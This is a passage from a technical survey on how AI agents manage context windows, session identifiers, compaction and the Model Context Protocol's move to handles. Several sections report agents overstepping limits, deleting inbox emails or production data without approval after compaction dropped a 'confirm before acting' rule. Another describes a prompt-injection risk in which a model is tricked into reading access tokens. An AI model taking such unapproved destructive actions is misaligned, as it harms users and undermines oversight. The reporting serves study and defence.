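The best argument for larger windows is that they avoid deletion. An agent with 800,000 tokens of history has to delete most of it to fit a 200,000-token window, but can keep all of it in a million-token one. The gains on *Oolong* and the small losses of Claude Opus 4.6 suggest that models can also learn to use much more of what they receive. If both trends continue, many tasks could run from start to finish in one context with little loss.

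A larger window doesn't by itself make a model better at using its context. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-Turbo and a version with four times the window performed almost identically on inputs that fit both. Training on longer texts can even make a model worse. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports that lengthening the training window improved next-token prediction at first and then worsened it.

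Longer inputs can reduce a model's performance even when it retrieves all the evidence. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that five models lost between 13.9% and 85% of their performance under this condition as inputs grew. The loss was similar when the evidence came immediately before the question. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) found a median loss of 10.4 percentage points across 26 models as inputs grew from 32K to 128K tokens, although one model lost nothing.

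Selecting text can still be better than supplying all of it. In one set of tests in *UNREAL* (2026), every tested amount of selected text gave better results than the full context. But the same paper shows that irrelevant passages chosen by a search interfere more than random ones, probably because they resemble the answer. A search that returns many such passages can therefore reduce the benefit of a shorter context.

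This evidence suggests that larger windows can postpone deletion, and avoid it altogether for tasks that fit. Larger windows may still not be enough, because models overlook text well within their limits. Newer models do this less on the same tests, so the weakness may not be permanent. But a session that continues long enough will outgrow any fixed window. Ding and colleagues also point out that testing whether a model can use what is in its window doesn't determine what an agent should keep for later.

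### Overlooked rules and missing rules

Suppose a user tells an agent never to change the production database, and 400 calls later the agent deletes a table from it. The user can't tell from the missing table which of two failures occurred. The model may have failed to follow a rule that was still in the context of that call, as Mistral Large 3 did with the ban on bullet points. Or the rule may no longer have been in the context, because the harness had dropped it or a summary had left it out.

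The event log may contain the rule whether or not the model's context did, so an investigator needs the exact context of the call that deleted the table. If the rule was missing, the harness should carry it into every new context. If the rule was there, the developer may have to repeat it closer to the current step, shorten the context or choose a different model. A permission check in the harness that blocks changes to the production database works in both cases, because it doesn't depend on the model following the rule.

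## Sessions and the identifiers that separate them

To check whether the rule was in the context of the call that deleted the table, an investigator first has to find the right event log. A service may store dozens of logs for each of thousands of users, and the harness files each log under a session identifier. The investigator also needs to know how much work one log covers, which depends on how the harness's developer defines a session.

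### What counts as one session

A session is a series of model calls and actions that the harness groups together and can continue as one activity. It can span many contexts. In Claude Code, for example, the `/compact` command frees up context within the same conversation, while `/clear` starts a new conversation with an empty context, according to Anthropic. The user can return to the old conversation later.

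Other writers end a session much sooner. In Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, a post from November 2025, a session lasts about as long as one context window, and "each new session begins with no memory of what came before." The post compares this to engineers working in shifts who know nothing about the previous shift. In Anthropic's trials, the model often ran out of context halfway through a feature and had to guess in the next session what had happened.

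Anthropic's developer guide *Work with sessions* uses "session" to mean the conversation history itself. OpenAI tells developers that they can keep using one stored conversation "across sessions, devices, or jobs", which makes a session smaller than a conversation. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools, a session was a connection between the agent's software and one tool server. Alexander (2026) found in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* that products differed on how long such a connection should last.

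The number of sessions in a day's work depends on where each one ends. Suppose a developer uses a coding agent from nine to five. The harness compacts the context twice in the morning, the developer clears it at noon, and there are no compactions in the afternoon. Over the day, the agent calls tools on one MCP server 40 times.

| A session ends | Example | Sessions that day |
|---|---|---|
| At every compaction or clearing | Roughly the usage in Anthropic's 2025 post | 4 |
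| Only when the user clears the context | Claude Code | 2 |
| When the application closes | Most desktop MCP clients, according to Alexander | 1 |
| After every tool call | ChatGPT's MCP client, according to Alexander | 40 |

The Claude Code usage is the most helpful for studying what agents lose, because a rule the user gave earlier in a session can be missing from the context of a later call in the same session. If every compaction ended the session, the rule would belong to a different session, and its loss would look like an ordinary fresh start. The drawback is that each harness sets its own session boundaries. If one agent breaks a rule in 3% of sessions and another in 6%, the second may simply have longer sessions.

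### What an identifier does

A session identifier is a key to stored state. Let H(*s*) be the history stored under identifier *s*. When a new message *m* arrives with *s*, the harness looks up H(*s*) and builds a context:

*c* = *g*(H(*s*), *m*)

Here *g* is whatever the harness does with the history, such as copying all of it or replacing part of it with a summary. The harness then calls the model with *c* and adds the message and the reply to H(*s*). The model doesn't receive *s* unless the harness writes it into *c*.

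The table follows two users, Ana and Ben, through an imaginary service that uses one model for everyone and copies the full history each time.

| Request | Identifier | Earlier requests in the context |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ana asks the agent to rename a function `sum_all` | The service creates A | None |
| 2. Ben asks for a German translation | The service creates B | None |
| 3. Ana asks what she has requested so far | A | 1 |
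| 4. Ben asks the same question in the same words | B | 2 |
| 5. Ana forks her session and asks for the name `add_up` instead | The service copies A to C | 1 and 3 |
| 6. Ana returns to her original session and asks for new tests | A | 1 and 3 |
| 7. Ana deletes her original session | A | No model call |
| 8. Ana asks for new tests in the fork | C | 1, 3 and 5 |
| 9. Ana tries to resume the session she deleted | A | No model call, because the service finds no history |

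Requests 3 and 4 have the same wording and go to the same model, but the answers differ because their histories are different. If the service mistakenly loaded B for Ana, she would get the answer that she had asked for a translation, and the model could not detect the mistake.

The session identifier doesn't enlarge the context window. If the history H(*s*) contains three million tokens and the window holds one million, every call must leave out at least two thirds of it. The harness can fetch a different part for the next call.

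The stored history can also be shorter than the conversation. OpenAI's *Context Engineering* (2025) provides code for a session object that keeps the last three user messages and everything after the earliest of them. In the example, a customer reports a blinking red light on a laptop and then adds that the laptop is an overheating MacBook Pro. After the customer sends three more messages, the object has deleted both statements from its store, so the same identifier no longer retrieves the customer's original problem.

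### Resuming, forking and deleting

A developer can resume a session, which continues it under the same identifier, or fork it, which copies its history to a new identifier and continues from there, leaving the original unchanged. Anthropic's kit supports both and also has a "continue" option that picks the most recent session in the current folder, so the developer doesn't have to keep track of identifiers.

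A fork copies the conversation but not the files. In the example, request 5 changes the function's name on disk, so when Ana returns to her original session for request 6, the context still contains `sum_all` while the file contains `add_up`. Anthropic warns developers about this. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code reduces the risk by adding a note to the context when a file the model read earlier has changed.

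Resuming a session doesn't always restore the full conversation. Anthropic explains that if Claude Code compacted the session, the resumed context contains the last summary in place of the messages it covers, along with any messages the compaction left alone and everything since. If a tool was running when the program crashed, Claude Code doesn't run it again.

The agent's permissions may change too. Claude Code has several permission modes, including one that asks before file edits and shell commands and another that allows common file operations without asking. If the user resumes a session by identifier from the terminal, Claude Code normally restores that session's mode. If the user switches to it from inside another session, Claude Code normally keeps the other session's mode. Two runs with the same identifier and history can therefore have different permissions, and an investigator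 can't tell from the conversation alone what the harness would have allowed.

Deleting varies the most of these operations. In the table, deleting A left its history in C because the fork had copied it. Someone who deletes a conversation to remove a password would have to delete the forks as well. In Claude Code, removing a background session with `claude rm` leaves its transcript on disk, where the user can still resume it, while `claude purge` deletes a project's transcripts. OpenAI keeps individual responses for 30 days by default, but that limit doesn't apply to items in a stored conversation. A developer can delete a conversation by sending its identifier, according to OpenAI's *Conversations*.

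A program can also fail to resume a session whose history still exists. Anthropic's kit stores each session in a folder named after the directory where the agent was working. If a program tries to resume the session from another directory, the kit can look in the wrong folder and return a new session. Unless the program checks for this, it will continue with an agent that has none of the earlier instructions. The command-line version of Claude Code searches other projects too, but if it finds copies of the transcript in two of them, it reports that it found nothing instead of choosing one.

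### How the designs differ

OpenAI offers developers two kinds of identifier. Every response has its own, which a developer can include in a new request to continue from that response. Two requests that continue from the same response create two branches, so forking needs no separate command. Alternatively, the developer can create a conversation with a single lasting identifier, and the service adds each new message, tool call and result to that conversation.

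Naming the previous response doesn't bring back everything from the previous call. Developers can put standing rules in a field called `instructions`, but OpenAI's *Create a model response* says these do not carry over to the next response. If a developer sends "never change the production database" in that field with the first request only, the rule is missing from the second call, even though the conversation is far too short for compaction. Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, has a parameter with the same name, but its *Multi-Turn Conversations* says later turns inherit the instructions. A developer who moved an agent from Aleph Alpha to OpenAI could therefore lose a rule without changing the agent's code.

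LangGraph, an open-source framework for building agents, saves checkpoints of the agent's state as the program runs and uses a thread identifier to retrieve the latest one. The state can include variables that the developer's program uses but never sends to the model. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has a conversation identifier. Programs attach it to their records of model calls so that engineers can find all the calls from one conversation.

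| Identifier | What it finds | What it adds to the next context |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI response | One response and the chain before it | The chain's messages, without earlier `instructions` |
| OpenAI conversation | A stored list of messages, tool calls and results | The stored items |
| Claude Code session | A transcript file | The history, or the last summary and what followed it |
| LangGraph thread | The latest checkpoint of the agent's state | Whatever the developer's program selects from that state |
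| OpenTelemetry conversation | Records of past calls | Nothing |

OpenTelemetry's identifier only describes what happened. If a programmer attaches the wrong one, the agent behaves the same, but an investigator will find the wrong calls. In the other systems, a wrong identifier changes what the model receives.

### Why the Model Context Protocol dropped sessions

An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as searching a shop's catalog or controlling a web browser. The agent's software connects to it as a client. In the November 2025 version of the standard, the client had to begin with an `initialize` request. The server could reply with a session identifier, which the client had to attach to every later request. A shop's server could keep a basket under that identifier, and the model could add items to the basket without receiving an identifier for it.

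Model Context Protocol (2026) removed the opening exchange and the session identifier on July 28, 2026, partly because sessions were hard to support at scale. Large services run many copies of a server and spread requests among them. If one copy holds a session in its memory, a request that reaches another copy fails, so the operator has to either send each client to the same copy every time or give all the copies a shared store. Google, which runs MCP servers on its cloud and helped lead the work on the change, reports that this design "hit a hard wall" there.

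Alexander argues for removing sessions because server developers could not predict how long one would last. Scale alone would have justified only making them optional. When ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, a shopping basket stored in the session disappeared before the agent could add a second item. A desktop client that kept one session until it closed would share the basket among all the user's conversations. Almost no client resumed an old session after a restart.

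Sessions also gave every kind of state the same boundary. Alexander describes an agent that starts several subagents to shop for different products. The subagents should share one basket, but each needs its own browser. If they share a session, they interfere with one another's browsing, and if they have separate sessions, they end up with separate baskets.

Sessions also led to wasted requests. A server could offer different tools in different sessions, so every subagent had to request the tool list from every server. With 20 subagents and 5 servers, that takes 100 requests. Without sessions, the parent agent can request each server's list once and share the 5 lists with its subagents.

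To estimate how many servers the change would affect, Alexander took a random sample of 1,000 open-source MCP servers and had a language model classify their code. In 90.0% of them, the application never referred to the session identifier, and only 2.5% stored application state under it. The sample may not represent large companies' private servers, which are more likely to rely on sessions.

Servers now keep state under handles, which are identifiers that a tool returns and the model passes back as an ordinary argument. For example, an agent calls `create_basket`, receives `bsk_a1b2c3`, and then calls `add_item` with that handle and the product. An agent serving two customers can create a basket for each, and a parent agent can give one handle to all its subagents while each opens its own browser. The handle is part of a tool result, so it is in the transcript and is still available when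 the user resumes the conversation. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that this also makes the state visible to anyone auditing the agent.

The change applies only to connections between agents and tool servers. Claude Code still has sessions, OpenAI still has conversations, and a user can resume either as before. Servers that run long tasks in the background could previously list them for the client, but Model Context Protocol (2026) removed that operation because a server can't safely limit the list to the right tasks without sessions.

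Old MCP sessions will continue to appear in logs for a while. The new software can answer clients that use the older version but doesn't preserve their sessions (Vaswani, *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28*, 2026), so a server that still needs those sessions has to run its old code alongside the new. On the day of the release, Anthropic was still adding support across its own products (*Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*, 2026).

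### When the handle leaves the context

With handles, the model has to supply the key that the client used to send automatically. Alexander acknowledges a risk: if the harness summarizes the conversation and leaves out the handle, the state is "orphaned". The server still has the basket, but the agent can't refer to it.

Alexander replies that compaction was already a problem in the old design, because an agent that lost its tool results would also have forgotten what was in a basket tied to the session. That's true, but as long as the connection lasted, the client would still have attached the session identifier to the next request, so the agent could have asked the server to show the basket again. With a handle, the agent can do that only if it still has the handle or the server offers a way to list baskets, which Alexander recommends but the protocol doesn't require.

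We can only infer what an agent would do next, since Alexander gives no measurements of how often agents lose handles or how they respond. Suppose a user asks for shoes, the harness compacts the context without keeping the handle, and the user then asks for socks and checkout. The agent might create a second basket and order only the socks. The same mistake could be more serious with a database transaction, which might keep other programs waiting until it expires, or with a rented server that continues to cost money.

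To prevent this, the harness can copy live handles into the new context, and a server can delete abandoned state after a fixed time and return a clear error. If the event log still contains the missing handle, the harness or a person can recover it. Harnesses can't easily identify which strings to save, because MCP has no marking for handles and `bsk_a1b2c3` looks like any other text. Alexander suggests that a later version of MCP could add one.

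### Identifiers and credentials

A session identifier determines which history the harness loads. Permission to read that history should depend on a login credential, such as a password or an access token, and not on the session identifier. Agent systems use several other labels that are easy to confuse with these two.

| Label | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Session identifier | Which stored history should the harness load? |
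| User identifier | Whose account is this? |
| Agent identifier | Which set of instructions and tools should the harness use? |
| Request identifier | Which reply belongs to which request? |
| Handle | Which basket, browser or transaction does the agent mean? |
| Login credential | Can the caller prove that it has permission? |

One user can have many sessions, and one session can include thousands of requests. An access token may expire and be replaced during a session without affecting the history.

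Treating a session identifier as proof of permission creates a security hole. Alexander gives the example of MCP's official Python software, which used the session identifier alone to decide where to send a request. It didn't check that the person making the request had started the session. Anyone with a valid login could take over another user's session by obtaining its identifier.

The remedy is to check the identifier and the login together on every request. Alexander compares this to a Google document, where anyone can copy the identifier from the web address, but a separate permissions list controls who can open the document. Handles need the same check, perhaps more urgently, because agents copy them into chat logs and subagents' prompts.

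When a server has no login, the handle has to serve as the credential, and Alexander recommends generating it with at least 128 bits of randomness. That many bits allow about 3.4 × 10³⁸ values, so an attacker making a billion guesses a second would need around 10²² years to try them all. Randomness doesn't help once someone has copied the handle from a log, so Alexander also recommends limiting its lifetime.

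Even good session separation doesn't protect against a stolen credential. In an early version of its hosted agent service, Anthropic kept access tokens in the same container where it ran code written by Claude. An attacker who tricked the model into reading those tokens could have used them to start new sessions without the original restrictions. Anthropic moved the tokens to where that code couldn't reach them.

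Data can also reach the wrong person even when every identifier is correct. On March 20, 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their own history. OpenAI traced the problem to a software library that fetched stored data over shared connections. If a server canceled a request at the wrong moment, the reply could remain on the connection and go to the next request, even one from a different user. The same bug may have exposed payment details, including the last four digits of a card number, for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour period. OpenAI fixed the library and added a check that the returned data belongs to the user who requested it.

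Tool servers have the same weakness. In June 2025, Asana, which makes project-management software, took its MCP server offline after finding a bug that could have shown one organization's data to users of the server at another. An agent connected to a server with such a bug could copy another company's data into its context and log, where it would remain after developers fixed the bug.

### Cases that test the definition

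Forking a session results in two sessions with the same history up to the fork. If an agent deletes a table and the user then forks the session, both transcripts contain the deletion, although it happened only once. Someone counting dangerous actions across transcripts would count it twice unless the records link the fork to the original.

A session can contain several contexts at once when an agent uses subagents. Anthropic's agent kit stores a subagent's transcript under the parent's session identifier, with an extra label to separate it from the main conversation. An investigator who opens only the main transcript will therefore miss most of the subagent's work. Some subagents in Claude Code start with a copy of the parent's conversation, so their context can include the user's rules when an ordinary subagent's doesn't.

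Two agents can also run under a single identifier. If a user resumes the same Claude Code session in two terminals without forking it, messages from both go into one transcript in the order they arrive. This is one session by definition, since the harness stores it as one and can continue it, but it may not be one conversation. If the user types "don't touch the database" in one terminal and the agent in the other changes the database a minute later, the transcript will make it look as if that agent ignored the instruction. The agent may never have received it, and only the exact context of its model call would show whether it did.

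A user can also resume a session with a different model. Claude Code normally keeps the session's model, but an example from Anthropic supplies both a session identifier and a model name. The session is still the same because the harness continues the same activity with the same history. The new model has different weights, so it may respond differently to an identical context. It also receives the old model's replies as if they were its own. If its context window is smaller, a 600,000-token history that fitted before may need compaction first. The log has to record the model for every call, because recording only one model name for the session could attribute one model's actions to another.

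## How an agent continues after its window is full

Once a session's history is longer than the context window, the harness has to choose what to include in the next call. Lin, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *Context as an Environment*, give this choice a mathematical form. Their paper describes Scroll, a program from the Chinese company Alibaba that manages an agent's context. They write the state of a session after *t* steps as

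*Sₜ* = (*Lₜ*, *Pₜ*, *Vₜ*)

Here *L* is the list of events, *P* is their full content, such as the complete output of a command, and *V* is anything derived from them, such as a summary or saved variables. The context of the next call, *cₜ*₊₁, can hold at most *C* tokens. The harness must build *cₜ*₊₁ from *Sₜ* at every step, although *S* keeps growing and *C* stays the same.

Compaction computes the next context as *cₜ*₊₁ = φ(*cₜ*, *eₜ*), where *eₜ* is the newest event and φ shortens the text when necessary. Because φ uses only the current context and the newest event, anything it leaves out is missing from all later contexts unless another event reintroduces it. A harness with access to all of *Sₜ* can retrieve an old event, but the harness or the model must select which one.

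### One session, six methods

Suppose an agent is moving an online shop to a new payment provider. Its window holds 1,000,000 tokens, and the harness intervenes at 900,000. The session has reached 2,500,000 tokens: 20,000 of instructions and tool definitions, 30,000 from the user, 450,000 written by the model, and 2,000,000 from the results of 2,000 tool calls.

At token 50,000, the user wrote "never change the production database". At token 400,000, a test showed that refunds in Japanese yen were a hundred times too large. The agent is about to write the refund code. The table compares six methods using illustrative sizes.

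| Method | Tokens in context | What the model receives, besides its instructions | What the agent can recover | What it must know to do so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the oldest turns | 900,000 | Everything since token 1,620,000 | Only what files and other outside systems still hold | Where to look |
| Clear old tool results | 560,000 | All messages and tool requests, with the latest 40,000 tokens of results | Results that a tool can produce again | Which request to repeat |
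| Write a handoff summary | 760,000 | A 10,000-token summary and everything since token 1,770,000 | Only what files and other outside systems still hold | Where to look |
| Write a summary and save the history | 760,000 | The same, with the location of the saved file | Any event, word for word | That something is missing, and what to search for |
| Use subagents | 540,000 | The parent's own work and 20 short reports | The subagents' transcripts, if the harness keeps them and allows access | Which report left something out |
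| Start afresh from notes | 235,000 | 15,000 tokens of notes and everything since token 2,300,000 | Whatever the notes refer to, if it still exists | That the notes are incomplete or out of date |

Dropping the oldest turns is the simplest method and needs no extra model call. In this example, it removes both the user's rule and the test result, and nothing in the remaining text shows that either existed. *SemaClaw* (2026) criticizes this method for discarding text by age rather than relevance, so an agent can contradict its earlier commitments without warning.

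Clearing old tool results keeps the rule, because the user's messages stay. Salle and colleagues tested a version of this method in OpenCode, an open-source coding harness. Their version keeps the latest 40,000 tokens of tool results and replaces older ones with a short placeholder, but only when this frees at least 20,000 tokens. The shop agent could still see that it had run the refund test, but not the result. It could run the test again, although the code may have changed since. This method also has a limit, because the model's own messages keep accumulating. At the same rate of growth, the context would reach 900,000 tokens after about 4.1 million tokens of history.

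For a handoff summary, the harness asks the model to summarize the work so far, then starts a new context with the original instructions, the summary and a request to continue. The shop session needs two compactions, at tokens 900,000 and 1,770,000. The model writes the second summary from a context that contains the first summary instead of the user's original words, so the rule survives only if both summaries include it. Salle and colleagues found that summaries often drop such rules. Semenov and Dorofeev (2026) also object in *Beyond Compaction* that a prose summary can lose the connection between a result and the decision based on it, and that the agent can't detect a summarizing error from the shortened context alone.

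Saving the history to disk keeps the original text available, but the agent can't load all 2.5 million tokens at once. It has to search for a term such as "refund" or "yen", or know roughly where to look. Harnesses can also move large tool results out of the context immediately. Strands Agents' *Context Management* describes a software kit that by default stores results of more than 1,500 tokens elsewhere and leaves a 750-token preview, with a tool for retrieving the rest. The default storage is lost when the program restarts, so an agent can still have the preview after the full result is gone.

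Subagents keep their reading out of the parent's context. In the example, 20 subagents each use 100,000 tokens and return a 2,000-token report. The yen error reaches the parent only if a report mentions it, and the rule about the production database reaches an ordinary subagent only if the parent passes it on.

Starting afresh from notes resembles using a handoff summary, but the agent writes the notes as it works, so it doesn't have to summarize everything when the window is nearly full. Lu, Tjoa and Cirac (2026), in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, combined notes with subagents to produce a computer-checked proof of a theorem from physics. A single agent session couldn't reliably hold the source papers, the code library, the state of the proof and the intended theorem, so the team split the work into smaller tasks and kept a shared description of the whole argument.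 Reviews found places where the code was correct but the description, after repeated edits, no longer matched it. An agent starting from those notes would have received false information about the code.

### When to compact and how much room to leave

Compaction needs free space in the window. When the model writes a summary, its context has to hold the old history, the request for a summary and the summary itself. The harness also usually checks the length only after a step, so one large tool result can push the context well past the threshold. The threshold *T* must therefore satisfy

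*T* + *d* + *p* + *s* ≤ *C*

where *d* is the most that one step can add, *p* is the length of the request and *s* is the length of the summary, including any reasoning the model does first. Suppose *d* is 40,000 tokens, *p* is 1,000 and *s* is 20,000. With a threshold of 900,000, the total is 961,000 and fits. With a threshold of 950,000, it is 1,011,000, and the summary may be cut off or the call may fail. The harness could prevent this by limiting the size of tool results.

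In *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the harness requests a summary by adding the request to the end of the existing context. The server can then reuse the keys and values it has already computed, which reduces the computation needed to summarize the whole history. A separate, cheaper model would have to process the history from the beginning, and its window might be too small.

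Harnesses compact the context at different thresholds. Strands Agents summarizes at 85% of the window, and Semenov and Dorofeev give 70–90% as the common range. *OptiMAS* (2026) uses three limits and takes stronger action at each one, so the first response can be mild. Compacting earlier keeps contexts shorter but requires rewriting them more often. With a threshold of 300,000 tokens, the shop session would need nine compactions instead of two, and each one would have to preserve the user's rule.

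### From paging to models that manage their own context

MemGPT (Packer et al., 2023) manages an agent's context much as an operating system moves pages between memory and disk. The model can call functions to move text between the active context and a larger external memory. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, describes a trade-off between raw history, which keeps the detail but becomes unmanageable, and summaries or retrieved passages, which use fewer tokens but can omit or distort something important.

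Later systems give the model more control over when to shorten its context. In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) give the model two actions, `branch` and `return`. The agent opens a branch for a subtask, does the work there, and returns a short message. The harness then removes the branch's steps from the context and keeps the message. A branch starts with the text of the main thread, so a rule visible in the main thread is also visible in the branch. The agent can't open a branch inside another branch.

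In Li and colleagues' SelfCompact method, the harness prompts the model at regular intervals to decide whether it is a good time to summarize. Under a short set of criteria, the model should summarize when it has finished a subtask or is close to an answer, and wait when it is in the middle of a derivation or stuck. It must support its decision with quotations from its own work. *AutoCompact* (2026) instead trains a coding model to decide when to compact, what to keep and how to continue. The trained model solved fewer tasks when the experimenters ignored its requests to compact, so the training alone doesn't explain the improvement.

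Semenov and Dorofeev's system, Context Window Lifecycle, removes parts of a full context instead of summarizing it. The agent labels each stretch of work as exploration or action and states which exploration each action depends on. When the context is too long, ordinary code removes the oldest finished actions first, since their effects are usually already in files. It can remove an exploration only after removing every action that depended on it, and it never removes the user's messages. The rule about the production database would therefore stay word for word. The yen error could still disappear if the agent mislabeled the test or left the error out of the description it writes at the end of an exploration.

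Semenov and Dorofeev acknowledge that frequent removals can make prompt caching cost more than it saves. They report that one session completed 89 tasks over 80 million tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy, but this is the developers' own result from an initial release.

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) introduced a method of the same name that keeps even the original input outside the context. A program stores the input as a Python variable and at first gives the model little more than the input's length and a short excerpt. The model writes code to search and divide the text, and the code can call a language model on each piece. For example, this code could use a language model to answer the same question about each of a thousand documents and store the answers, without putting all the documents into the main context.

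Scroll applies this approach to the history of a session. It keeps every event in a log and lets the model search the log and process the results in Python. Only the text this code prints goes into the next context. When the context becomes too long, Scroll first replaces old tool results with pointers to the log. If this doesn't free enough space, it replaces longer stretches of history with short headlines that include the addresses of the original events.

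### How the methods compare

Lindenbauer and colleagues (2025) compared summarizing with a simpler method, masking, which replaces tool results older than a fixed number of turns with a placeholder. Salle and colleagues report that masking solved as many tasks as summarizing, at a lower cost, on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The runs were fairly short and both methods kept the original task in the context, so the comparison supports masking as a way to save money but doesn't test whether instructions survive repeated compaction.

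Li and colleagues compared five approaches on 150 questions from each of three web-research benchmarks. The three methods between "No compaction" and "SelfCompact" in the table acted when the context reached 30% of the window. The figures are average accuracy in percent.

| Method | GLM-4.7-Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 | MiMo-V2-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compaction | 36.6 | 54.6 | 48.9 |
| Delete all earlier work | 38.2 | 57.5 | 52.1 |
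| Keep only the last three turns | 41.2 | 59.6 | 55.4 |
| Summarize | 41.5 | 59.3 | 54.7 |
| SelfCompact | 46.4 | 63.9 | 59.2 |

Keeping only the last three turns worked about as well as summarizing. Even deleting all the earlier work was better than keeping everything, partly because an agent without compaction had to stop when its window was full. Deletion also does less harm in these tasks because an agent can usually repeat a web search, though it couldn't recover an instruction that a user gave only once this way.

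SelfCompact had the highest average for all three models. When Li and colleagues removed its criteria and let GLM-4.7-Flash decide freely, accuracy fell from 46.4% to 41.0%, about the same as summarizing at a fixed threshold. The large savings they claim are mostly relative to no compaction. SelfCompact cost more per question than fixed summarizing for two of the three models, for example $0.07 against $0.05 for GLM-4.7-Flash. They tested only open-weight models and suggest that the leading commercial ones may need less guidance.

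More than half of Context-Folding's lead over summarizing on web research came from special training that penalized poor use of branches. With that training, the folding agent scored 62.0% on 150 web-research questions, while a summarizing agent built on the same model scored 52.7%. With the same standard training as the summarizing agent, the folding agent scored 56.7%. On software tasks, the difference under standard training was only 1.4 points.

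The advantage of Recursive Language Models depends heavily on the task. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5 questions with 6 to 11 million tokens of documents. The recursive version scored 91.3 and a compaction agent scored 70.5, but OpenCode scored 94.0 with the documents stored in files. The compaction agent was at a disadvantage because the smaller GPT-5-nano wrote its summaries. On a task that required comparing pairs of entries across a 32,000-token input, the recursive version scored 58.0, OpenCode with files scored 4.8 and plain GPT-5 scored 0.1. That input fits easily in GPT-5's window, so the gain came from using code and separate calls to work through the text. Both tasks supplied the text at the start, unlike a session in which the agent creates most of the history itself.

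In Scroll's most useful comparison, Lin and colleagues ran four agents with the same model, Qwen3.8-Max, and the same tools on LOCA, a benchmark in which the amount of information in the agent's environment grows. They measured the percentage of tasks each agent completed.

| Agent | 128,000 tokens | 256,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizes its history | 86.7 | 65.3 |
| Retrieves removed history with a search tool | 88.0 | 66.7 |
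| Uses tools through code | 89.3 | 85.3 |
| Scroll | 89.3 | 86.7 |

At 256,000 tokens, Scroll scored 21.4 points higher than summarizing, and an agent that only used its tools through code scored 20 points higher. Most of the benefit on this benchmark therefore seems to come from keeping large tool results out of the context, and little from Scroll's log. The 1.4-point difference between Scroll and the code agent is also weak evidence, because each task ran only once. The paper claims a 37.4-point lead over the best published agent, but the two systems use different models.

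The log mattered more in a test of memory for conversations totaling about 10 million tokens. Scroll scored 73.1, while a version that summarized the history and discarded the original scored 19.9. Many questions required exact values or the order of events. For one question, a user had planned 14 tasks for a work period and later changed the number to 17. Scroll found both statements in the log and used the later one. The figures for Context-Folding, SelfCompact, Recursive Language Models and Scroll come from their developers, so independent tests might find smaller advantages.

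### Why a complete log is not enough

In another question from the same test, a user asks how to map out the route for an upcoming trip. Earlier in the history, the user had repeatedly asked for routes that avoid tolls. The log contains these messages word for word, and the agent can search it. But the agent takes the question to be about which mapping app the user prefers. None of its 14 searches includes "toll", "fee", "avoid" or "cost". One early search returns a passage about avoiding tolls, but the agent doesn't follow it up. It recommends two apps and scores zero.

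To use information that is no longer in its context, an agent has to decide to look for it, write a search that finds it, and recognize that the result matters. If the chances of these steps are 50%, 80% and 90%, the agent uses the information only 36% of the time, even though it is all still in the log. Better storage doesn't make the agent more likely to look. Salle and colleagues found that saving the full history to a file was no better than ordinary summarizing, as one would expect if agents seldom know what to look for.

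An agent can load more of the history and still miss details in it. When asked to describe how a user's travel habits had changed, Scroll fetched all 4,448 messages from the relevant dates into Python, but read mainly the beginning and end of each conversation. It missed a three-hour driving limit and a sleep goal mentioned in the middle, and its answer scored 0.42 out of 1.

Reminders in the context can give the agent a reason to search. Removing Scroll's headlines lowered its overall score by only 1.8 points, but its score for following the user's preferences fell from 89.1 to 74.9. The headlines take up little space but show the agent what kind of history it could retrieve. They can still fail, as the toll question shows.

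The alternative is to keep important text in every context. Strands Agents has a mode in which the model can pin messages to exempt them from later summarizing and deletion. Pinning the rule about the production database would take only a few tokens. The yen error is harder to protect this way because, when the test ran at token 400,000, the agent might have had no reason to expect to need the result two million tokens later.

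## Rules lost or invented when a history is summarized

On February 23, 2026, Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, posted on X that she had told her OpenClaw agent, an open-source personal assistant, to "confirm before acting" and then watched it "speedrun deleting" her inbox. A Business Insider headline that day quoted her as saying "I had to RUN to my Mac mini". *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the post and the article and describes an experiment designed around the incident.

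These words give the instruction and the outcome, but they don't show whether compaction removed the instruction or the model overlooked it. An experiment could only show whether compaction can cause this kind of failure.

Wang and colleagues asked an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to review an inbox and suggest deletions, and told it "don't act until I tell you to." The agent could list, read and delete emails. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness replaced it with a summary. The agent then received a scripted message to continue, which did not authorize any deletions.

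In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. The instruction to get approval was missing from 75 of the summaries. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those 75 sessions (37%) and in 2 of the other 25 (8%). The before-and-after comparison is between parts of the same sessions, so the message to continue may also have contributed to the deletions.

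When the scripted message repeated the instruction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. In one session, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails, an error that repeating the instruction doesn't correct.

### When a summary omits a rule

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured the effect of a missing rule under tighter control. Each test session starts with a rule, such as a ban on sending email outside the company. Several turns of harmless work follow, and then the user asks for something the rule prohibits, such as emailing a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checks the agent's tool call for the prohibited effect. Chen ran nine of these tasks three times for each combination of seven models and seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 sessions (189 per condition). The table shows four of the conditions.

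| Condition | Sessions in which the agent did what the rule prohibits |
|---|---|
| No rule | 47% |
| Rule visible in the full history | 0% |
| History compacted | 30% |
| History compacted, rule re-inserted | 0% |

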